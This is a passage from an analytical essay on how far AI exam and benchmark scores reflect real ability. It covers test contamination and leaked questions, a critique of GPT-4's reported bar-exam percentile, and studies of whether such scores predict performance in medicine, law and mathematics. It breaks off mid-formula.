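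Scores fell by up to about 8% on the new problems, though the strongest models did about equally well on both sets. Models that were more likely to generate the original problems word for word also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization was one cause. Even models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, did 6% worse but still solved more than half of them.

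The researchers thought it more likely that strong models did well because they had learned to solve such problems, whether or not they had seen them, than because their developers were more careful to keep the benchmark out of the training data. Among Mistral's models, only the largest showed no drop, and the researchers doubted that Mistral had protected only that model from contamination.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems.

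| Model | 100 original problems | New versions |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |

Most models did worse when the numbers in the problems changed, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. Their evidence for a drop is open to dispute because they treated the score on the original problems as exact, when a score of 87 out of 100 has a margin of error of about seven points. They acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant under a test proposed by Ivanova and others that allows for this uncertainty.

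Another version added an irrelevant detail, such as five kiwis being smaller than average in a problem about how many someone picked. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1% and o1-preview's to 77.4%. The models failed to ignore a distraction, as in the car wash question, and this isn't good evidence of contamination.

### Medical exams with the right answer removed

Medical licensing questions are an obvious target for the same kind of experiment, because models score very highly on them. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark that includes questions from the US medical licensing exam, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions, and six models answered both versions of those 68.

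| Model | Original questions | Changed questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The change is meant to keep a model from looking for a familiar answer. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* made the same change to a physics exam and describes it as forcing the model to rule out every wrong option.

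But changing the question this way also changes the task. On the original question, a test taker can pick the best of four options, while on the changed one they must be sure that three plausible options are all wrong. Doctors might lose marks too, but Bedi and colleagues did not test any. The drops show that these models were less reliable than their original scores suggested, but not how much of those scores came from memory. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering, lost the least.

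### Leaks in 2026

The clearest recent evidence comes from models that recite test questions that were not in their prompts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which have been through pre-training but not the usual post-training. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" in one programming problem.

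A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any options and the reference answer.

| Benchmark | Leaked by ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Leaked by DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 9.1% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 0% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 80.1% | 0.8% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 34.6% | 0% |
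| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 6.9% | under 0.1% |
| AGIEval, English part (SAT, LSAT and similar exams) | 3.8% | 1.9% |

The leak rate for actual exam questions (bottom row) is low. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can remember an answer even if it cannot recite a long reading passage word for word.

The researchers also recalculated each score with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among the four models. This penalty is harsh because it assumes that the model couldn't have solved any leaked question by itself, which amounts to setting m to zero in the formula.

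On GSM8K, for example, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2% when the questions it had recited earned no credit. Those questions made up 80.1% of the test, and ERNIE answered about 92% of them correctly, compared with about 86% of the rest. If the rest were new to it, the leak raised its score by about 5 points, not 74. But a model that has memorized four-fifths of a test has probably seen the other fifth as well, so GSM8K can't show how good ERNIE is at math.

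Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, looked for signs that models had memorized medical exam questions. They gave 12 models only the answer options for 2,576 questions and asked them to write the missing question. A separate model judged whether the result matched the original. The two best models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, succeeded on about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest on 9.3%.

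On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. For a model that can reconstruct a quarter of an exam, the formula gives a boost of only about two points. The true boost could be lower, since a model may guess a question from distinctive options, and easier questions may be easier to reconstruct. It could also be higher, since a model may have seen questions it can't reconstruct. Still, each model got most of its correct answers on questions it couldn't reconstruct, so memory of this kind explains only a small part of the scores.

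Average accuracy fell much further, from 82.3% to 50.9%, when the options were removed and models had to write their own answers. Contamination needn't be the reason, because options help anyone who can rule some of them out. A question such as "Which of the following is the best next step?" may also have several sensible answers without the options.

A small test from South Korea shows how hard it can be to tell memory from other shortcuts. In *지문없이 문제만 보여줬는데도…AI, 수능 문제 다 맞혀냈다*, 장 (2026) reports that an AI system correctly answered all four literature questions it was given from the previous year's college entrance exam without seeing the accompanying passages. With five options per question, guessing would achieve that once in 625 attempts. The system may have remembered the exam, known the literary works, or found clues in the options.

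### When practice helps with unseen questions

Spiesberger and colleagues found that training a model on some of a test's questions can raise its accuracy on the others, an effect the formula leaves out. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning problems. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. In a more realistic experiment, in which only 4 in 10,000 training examples were reworded questions, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

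The model didn't improve on a related benchmark of detective stories. This comparison is weak because the model had scored close to chance there from the start, but gains on other benchmarks mostly didn't carry over either. The model seems to have learned how to do one particular test.

This is much like the problem Davis saw in the Regents exams. An evaluator can remove every question that was in a model's training data and still get an inflated score, because the model was trained on other questions of the same type. A new exam from a familiar series doesn't fully solve the problem either.

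### Exams that are newer than the model

Strong models now do extremely well on exams they can't have seen, which is the best evidence against contamination as a general explanation for their high scores. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 before the University of Tokyo's 2026 exam, and the model outscored every human applicant in science.

South Korea held its national college entrance exam on November 19, 2026. The next day, *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had answered all 74 English reading and math questions correctly. The free version of ChatGPT got all 28 English questions right but only 32 of the 46 math questions. *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* (이, 2026) reported that in a test at Soonchunhyang University, the newest models from OpenAI and Google earned a perfect 450 points, while the best Korean model scored over 35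 points lower.

Jung's test was informal, and the models differed in their settings and tools. A model with web access might have found published answers, which an evaluator can prevent by turning off search. But the models couldn't have memorized the questions in training, and several from different companies did very well. So old exam questions in the training data no longer plausibly explain most of a leading model's high score on a school exam.

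In other areas, models can still score lower on new versions of familiar tasks. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier experiment with 89 programming tasks, small changes to the requirements or starting code lowered the success rate of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, from 83.8% to 68.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may have made the tasks harder, but both models had much more room to lose points than a model with near-perfect exam scores.

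An exam is certain to be new to a model only if it appeared after the model's release. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports full marks on the theory part of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad for a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Students took that exam in July 2025, six months after the model's stated cutoff but before Google released the model in February 2026. The paper points out that a cutoff usually describes only the pre-training data. Developers can add later material in post-training, so the model may have been trained on the exam.

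That leaves evaluators little time to use a new exam. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists training cutoffs as late as June 2026 for models in use that October, and several Chinese developers state no cutoff. An annual exam gives an uncontaminated result for models that already exist when students take it, but the next generation may have been trained on it. Evaluators who want to use the same questions for longer have to keep them secret.

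## Comparing a model with human test takers

A model's exam percentile can be misleading even if the model has never seen the questions. The best-known case is GPT-4's bar exam result from 2023. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) report in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* that OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for their exam questions and found none. But OpenAI's claim that the model scored in the top 10% of test takers depended on which test takers it was compared with, who marked its essays and how it took the exam.

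### How GPT-4 got 298 points

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, takes 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions for 200 points, write six essays for 120, and do two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from a packet of documents, for 80. Most states that use the exam require between 260 and 270 points to pass.

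GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 68% for people. GPT-4's result converts to 157 points. Katz and colleagues gave its essays and its practical tasks an average of 4.2 out of 6 each, which they counted as 84 and 56 points. The total is 297, one point below the 298 that OpenAI reported.

The 84 and 56 points are each 70% of the maximum, just as 4.2 is 70% of 6. On the real exam, examiners scale the written marks to the multiple-choice results so both halves have about the same average and spread. An average of 4.2 could therefore be worth more or fewer than 140 points, depending on how well the other candidates wrote.

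### Why the February group was the wrong one

OpenAI gave sources for most of its exam percentiles but not for the bar exam percentile. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the likely origin. A footnote in an early draft of the study by Katz and colleagues mentioned a "percentile chart from a recent exam administration." The best-known charts online came from Illinois, which then had its own, similar exam. On its February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

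Most people who take the bar exam in February already failed it in July. On the Illinois charts, the median candidate scored about 264 in February and 282 in July, and GPT-4's score is only at about the 68th percentile for July. February candidates are still a weak comparison group. NCBE (2026) estimates that 71% of those who took the multiple-choice part in February 2026 were repeating it, and the average score was 131.2. NCBE (2026) announced in September that about 24% of July candidates were repeaters and the average was 140.7.

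Martínez wanted to compare GPT-4 with people taking the exam for the first time, but no such percentiles existed, so he estimated them. He assumed that total scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. First-time takers averaged 143.8 on the multiple-choice part, and because examiners scale the written part to match, he doubled this to get an average total (μ) of 287.6. For the standard deviation (σ), which measures how widely scores spread around the average, he used New York's passing score and pass rate:

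σ = (x − μ) / z

In this formula, x is the passing score, and z is the standard normal value whose percentile equals the share of people who failed. His published results imply a standard deviation, σ, of about 34 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore (298 − 287.6) / 34 ≈ 0.31 standard deviations above average, and about 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point. The estimate doesn't depend much on σ, since 30 points would give the 64th percentile and 40 points the 60th. It depends more on the average. If first-time takers averaged five points more, GPT-4 would be at about the 56th percentile.

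He then removed everyone below 270, the most common passing score, to compare GPT-4 with people who could become lawyers. On the same curve, about 30% of first-time takers score below 270 and 32% score between 270 and 298. GPT-4 therefore outscores 32 of every 70 people who pass, or about 46%. Martínez gives about the 48th percentile in his abstract but the 45th in his table, which fits this calculation better.

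| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 15th percentile in the bottom row is a little too low. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written part, but a candidate can pass with 130 there and 145 on the multiple-choice part. Including such candidates would raise GPT-4's percentile, though probably not by much, because people who do well on one part tend to do well on the other.

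Even the best norm group has a weakness, because candidates need only pass and so have little reason to aim for a high score. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) describes a talk to New York lawyers in which Martínez made this point. He compared candidates to people who have to run a mile in seven minutes for a military fitness test and don't train to run it any faster.

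### Who marked the essays

Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practicing attorney, discussed GPT-4's essays and agreed on a mark for each. They compared the essays with "representative good answers" that Maryland publishes from candidates who passed. Nobody outside Maryland's board knows what marks those answers received, so they are a poor guide to whether an essay deserves a 4 or a 5.

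Official graders, by contrast, are trained and use a detailed list of the points each answer should cover. Before marking the real exam, they grade 30 practice essays without seeing one another's marks, to check that they apply the same standard. Martínez found no sign that Katz and colleagues had done any of this, and at first the researchers knew which essays were GPT-4's. They did send samples to other lawyers without identifying the writer, and those lawyers gave marks at least as high. The researchers also say they tried to mark conservatively and could not reproduce the official process.

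Research on law exams suggests that informal marking can be unreliable. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews this research and describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. Reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17, where 1 is perfect. Other studies found that longer answers and legal jargon earn higher grades, which could favor a language model. Scoring guides written for a particular question make graders agree more, though some remain stricter than others.

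A small marking error would change the percentile a good deal. Martínez calculated that if GPT-4's written part deserved nine points fewer, it would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time takers. He didn't have the essays marked again, so he couldn't say what the right score was.

*Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* repeated the multiple-choice part of the exam, giving GPT-4 the questions 50 times with various settings. The model averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original result.

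### Prompts, hints and repeated attempts

Martínez also tested how much the prompt mattered. One prompt said only "Please answer the following question" before each question. The other told GPT-4 that it was taking the bar exam, specified the answer format and included sample questions with explanations. The longer prompt raised accuracy from 70.9% to 79.5%, or from about 150 to 164 points, which moved the model from the 64th to the 87th percentile among first-time takers. Its multiple-choice percentile had changed less when first-time takers replaced the February group.

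The better prompt wasn't necessarily unfair, since most human candidates take expensive preparation courses. But an evaluator who tries many prompts on the same exam and reports the best result gives the model an advantage people don't have. An earlier bar exam study by some of the same researchers had a headline score of 50.3% for an older model, using the best prompt and settings. The averages were between 42% and 46%. For GPT-4, Katz and colleagues reported averages instead. On most other multiple-choice exams, OpenAI tested its method on one version of the exam, then ran the model once on a different version for the final score.

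Keeping the best of several attempts can raise a score even more. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. OpenAI gave GPT-4 ten attempts at each Codeforces problem, but its rating was still very low.

Evaluators sometimes change the questions too. On the essay part of the bar exam, Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 one subquestion at a time and lightly reworded it, because this produced more detailed answers. Aristo's developers left out questions with diagrams. For questions that required a written answer, OpenAI had people describe the diagrams in words, which spared the model some of the work of interpreting them. On the multiple-choice math section of the GRE, GPT-4 scored at the 80th percentile with the images and the 62nd without them.

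The exam's wording may also help a model. *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam* (Barros, Moore and Barros-King, 2025) argues that bar exam questions name the legal issue and leave the candidate to apply the law. Barros is a law school dean who helps write some of these questions. One essay question lists three objections to evidence and asks how the judge should rule on each. A law school exam is more likely to tell a story and ask students to find the issues themselves.

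In one property law question given to GPT-4, Beth sells her land to Carl and tries to reserve a driveway across it for her neighbor Abe. Most states don't let a seller reserve such a right for a third person. GPT-4's answer listed general points about driveway rights but missed this rule, and would have earned a failing grade. When the researchers added the words "rule against reservations in a third person", GPT-4 explained the rule well but still reached the wrong conclusion. It also answered only 55% of 98 multiple-choice questions on property law correctly.

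This objection is weaker for newer models. In August 2025, GPT-5 found the issue without help in all three of their examples and answered 94% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

### Time, computing power and outside help

Bar exam candidates have an average of 1 minute 48 seconds for each multiple-choice question. GPT-4 reportedly finished the whole exam in six minutes, so a time limit designed for people hardly affects a model. The amount of computing a model can use and what it can look up or remember matter more, as with GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles.

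More computing doesn't always improve a model's exam grades. In spring 2025, law professors at the University of Maryland gave their final exams to OpenAI's o3, with its reasoning effort set to "high", and graded it on the same curve as their students. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that it got three A+s. A year later, the professors gave their exams to the newer GPT-5.5 at a higher setting, "xhigh". The same blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that its grades ranged from A+ to B+, with two A+s, and that by some measures it did worse than o3. With so few exams, the difference could easily be due to chance.

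The professors traced o3's lowest grade, in administrative law, to its training cutoff. The Supreme Court had since overturned *Chevron*, a major precedent on when courts defer to government agencies. o3 could have learned this from a web search. Martínez, by contrast, thinks GPT-4 had an advantage on the bar exam. People take the exam without books, but he thinks a model trained on so much text is in effect taking it with the books open. The comparison goes a little far, since candidates also rely on what they have memorized, and GPT-4 couldn't look anything up.

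### What a corrected percentile can still tell us

A percentile with the right norm group is still useful because it shows how hard the exam is for people. GPT-4 beat roughly six in ten first-time takers, nearly all of whom had spent years studying law. The same method put its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at about the 2nd percentile. Martínez himself called the improvement impressive. If the essay marks are roughly right, the separate figures for multiple choice and writing also point to a weakness that the total score doesn't show.

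The claim that GPT-4 passed is safer than any claim about its percentile. It scored 158 points on multiple choice, so it needed only 112 of the 200 writing points to reach the passing score of 270. It would have passed even if the researchers had overestimated its written work by 25 points.

These conclusions hold even if GPT-4 doesn't reason as a person does. The percentile measures only the share of people who scored lower on this exam, not whether a high score predicts good legal work.

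### What a fair comparison would report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, is a good starting point. It asks developers who compare a model with people to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and what qualifications they had. Developers are also asked to describe the conditions and resources those people had and any differences from the model's test. Those who make no such comparison are asked to explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three model reports from spring 2025 against the standard and found noticeable differences.

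For an exam, evaluators should also report:

- the date of the exam behind the percentile, and the share of repeat takers
- the exact prompts, and which questions they used to develop them
- the number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or the best result
- the model's tools, reasoning setting and computing cost
- any questions they left out, split up, reworded or described in words
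- the scoring guide for essays, the graders' training, and whether they knew which answers came from the model

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by having people and models answer the same questions and hiding who wrote each answer from the graders. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study that did this with 40 questions on contract law. Sixteen law professors wrote answers, then compared answers without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written them. The AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This is better evidence than GPT-4's essay marks, though the professors may have put less effort into their answers than a candidate whose license is at stake.

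### Bar exam results since GPT-4

Newer models do much better on the multiple-choice part. LawNext's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) describes a test run by the company that makes DescrybeLM, a legal AI system. On 200 practice questions from NCBE, DescrybeLM got all 200 right, ChatGPT 5.2 got 187, Gemini 3 Pro 184 and Claude Opus 4.5 177. GPT-4 got about 151 in 2023. The company had an interest in the result, and it acknowledges that any of the models may have seen the questions in training. The questions seem to come from the same commercially available practice exam that Katz and colleagues used three years earlier.

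Results for the whole exam are much harder to find. In June 2026, the *Uniform Bar Exam* page on the website LLM Stats still listed only GPT-4, with a score of 0.900. That appears to be the disputed percentile, since its 298 points out of 400 would be 0.745.

The exam is also changing. Ten jurisdictions used a new version, the NextGen Uniform Bar Exam, in July 2026, and others will adopt it over the next two years. Its scores range from 500 to 750, and NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) warns against comparing them with scores from the old exam. Evaluators who want to compare a future model's score with GPT-4's score of 298 will have to give that model the old exam.

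## Whether exam scores predict performance at work

The graders may have been too generous, but GPT-4 would have passed the bar exam anyway. A law firm wants to know whether a model can do a lawyer's work, and how well exam scores predict that is called their predictive validity. Researchers have begun to study the predictive validity of exams for AI systems, as College Board does for the SAT, and the results differ between medicine, law and mathematics.

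### Why a license means something for a person

American doctors take their licensing exam in stages, during and after four years of medical school. After graduating, most treat patients for at least three years under senior doctors, who can hold them back or dismiss them. Lawyers get less supervision, but nearly all have a law degree, and the state looks into their character before admitting them to the bar. The exams only have to catch gaps that these other checks might miss.

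An exam for people can leave out skills that their training already tests. Until 2020, the US medical licensing exam included a day of interviewing and examining actors who played patients. The organizers suspended this part during the pandemic and dropped it in 2021. For people, the loss is small, because about 95% of American students passed at the first attempt and medical schools test the same skills. But a language model hasn't been to medical school, so passing the rest of the exam doesn't show that it can find out from a patient what is wrong.

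### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Oxford researchers, suggests that this gap matters. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

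The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each talked to a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Chose the right level of care, working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to users |
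|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. All four groups chose the right level of care about 43% of the time.

Information got lost in both directions. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important symptoms, and only seven of those users added more later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. About a third of these were correct, and users were poor at picking the right ones. The models could also be inconsistent. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

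Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions, taken from the MedQA benchmark. For every combination of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than its users' success rate at naming conditions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored under 20%. The two sets of results were largely uncorrelated, so the exam scores didn't predict which scenarios users would struggle with.

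The researchers also replaced the human users with a language model that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results for each scenario did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

With only three models, the study can't show whether models with higher exam scores generally make better advisers. Some comparisons also rest on very few exam questions, such as six about tinnitus. The participants weren't really ill, and the models date from 2024, so a newer model might ask better questions. Still, people using a model that was right 95% of the time on its own were right far less often.

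### Doctors and real patients

The evidence is mixed on whether doctors get more out of a model because they know which symptoms to mention. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the doctors failed to benefit, though they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

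In a second trial, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. A model may therefore help more with some parts of a doctor's job than others, but the trials differed in too many ways to tell which parts.

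Written cases are tidier than hospital records, so they may make a model look better than it is. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency room. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced doctors each listed possible diagnoses from the information available at three points in each patient's visit. Two other doctors graded the lists without being told who had written them, and could seldom guess.

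| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is good evidence that a model's skill at written cases can carry over to real ones, but it covers only one part of the job. The doctors in the comparison also worked from text, so they couldn't see how ill a patient looked. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency staff often have to decide who needs treatment first and where to send them, rather than find the exact diagnosis. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gave only the figures for arrival, where the gap was widest. The researchers themselves had become more careful. They dropped the word "Superhuman" from the title of their 2024 preprint,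 *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, when they published in *Science*.

Models can also do better with patients if developers design them to ask questions. Google's AMIE interviews patients about their symptoms, asks follow-up questions to test possible diagnoses, and lets patients correct its summary before it suggests a diagnosis. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE talked to 100 patients up to five days before their appointments at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. In 90% of cases, the diagnosis in the patient's file eight weeks later was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

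That figure may be a little high, because the patients' doctors received AMIE's list before the appointment and it could have influenced what they wrote in the file. The study also had no control group and excluded emergencies and mental health problems. Other doctors, who didn't know who had written the treatment plans, rated AMIE's about as safe and appropriate as the clinic's, but less practical and less cost-effective. Examiners have little reason to test on a licensing exam whether a plan suits a particular clinic and patient.

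Even good advice may not make patients healthier. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), which covered 39,849 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, found that clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with an AI assistant. A randomized trial at Penda's clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors in Kenya. The researchers assigned the officers to work with or without GPT-4o, which read the officers' notes and offered advice without being asked.

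Experts gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the model. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those officers' patients, compared with 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the data were consistent with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The model may have helped a little. The researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays.

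Part of the problem, again, was that officers often didn't fully follow the model's advice. The researchers reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model gave its most serious kind of warning. Experts judged about 92% of the warnings wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5% of them.

The British study and the Kenyan trial both used GPT-4o, though in different versions. It didn't help members of the public, but it improved the written work of clinical officers. Nobody could have predicted this from its exam score, since the difference came mostly from who was using it and how.

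### Legal research and invented cases

Lawyers have to find the cases that support an argument and check that those cases exist. The bar exam doesn't test this, because candidates rely on rules they have memorized or on documents the examiners supply. Examiners also don't need to test whether candidates make up court decisions, because hardly any would. Davis makes the same argument about why exams don't test what any fool knows.

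The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York lawyer suing an airline filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023 a federal judge fined the lawyer, a colleague and their firm $5,000. The lawyer filed the brief on March 1, 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, so he used an older model that couldn't pass the bar exam. The case therefore doesn't quite show that bar exam results mean nothing, though people often cite it as proof of that.

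The problem continued as models improved. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court cases involving invented material, many of them brought by people without a lawyer. The database can't show how often models make things up, because nobody knows how many court documents people wrote with AI and checked properly.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) measured how often AI systems made errors on about 200 legal research questions. GPT-4 had already passed the bar exam, beating the average candidate on the multiple-choice questions, but it gave false answers or cited sources that didn't support them 43% of the time. That error rate would be unacceptable in a law firm's researcher. Commercial tools that search a legal database before answering made the same kinds of errors between 17% and 33% of the time.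 These systems are now old, and some of the questions contained false assumptions meant to mislead them, so error rates in ordinary work may be lower.

AI has done better at drafting. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students six tasks, such as writing a persuasive letter or analyzing a complaint. The students worked with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal tool called Vincent AI that looks up sources, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work and made them more productive on most tasks. o1-preview deepened their analysis but led to some invented material. Students with Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI.

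Bar exam scores may be some evidence of a model's legal reasoning, which also fits the Stanford study in which law professors usually preferred AI answers to their colleagues'. But the scores are very weak evidence that the model's citations are real, because that depends heavily on whether it can look things up, which a bar exam taken from memory doesn't test.

### From the Olympiad to open problems

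Mathematics is the strongest case for taking exams seriously. When systems from Google and OpenAI did very well at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, there were good reasons to doubt that this was much evidence of research ability. Contest problems have solutions that a talented teenager can find in a few hours, while a researcher may work for years on a question without knowing whether it has an answer.

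Ten months later, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), though a mathematician disputes who deserves credit for the method. djbinder's LessWrong analysis, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

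The contest results deserved to be taken seriously, but the order of events doesn't show whether the scores predicted the research or both simply rose as models improved. Contest problems are easier than research, so more computing power and better training would raise a model's contest score before its research ability, even if practice on contests contributed nothing.

To separate the two, researchers would have to compare systems from the same period that have different contest scores, and count the open problems each solves with the same resources. That comparison is getting harder as more systems reach top scores on the Olympiad. Huawei and Xiaohongshu had perfect scores in 2026, but neither company produced the two proofs described above.

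Still, it's reasonable to expect some real transfer, because the contest and research both require the system to write a proof, and everything it needs can be put in text. Failed attempts also do little harm, since a computer program can check the proofs and discard the invalid ones, whereas a doctor can't try thousands of treatments on a patient and keep only the one that worked. If a system finds a valid proof in only one attempt in a thousand, and its attempts are independent, its chance of finding at least one in 3,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

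Solving problems is also only part of a mathematician's work. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), twenty-five Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. If they are right, even solving a research problem has the same limitation as passing an exam.

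### One factor behind many benchmarks

Correlations between AI benchmarks also support using exams as a rough signal. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. For pairs from different categories, such as math and coding, the median was still 0.68. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed ten benchmarks and 156 models and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Human scores show a similar pattern, called the positive manifold, in which people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others.

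Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale with an equation similar to the SAT's:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

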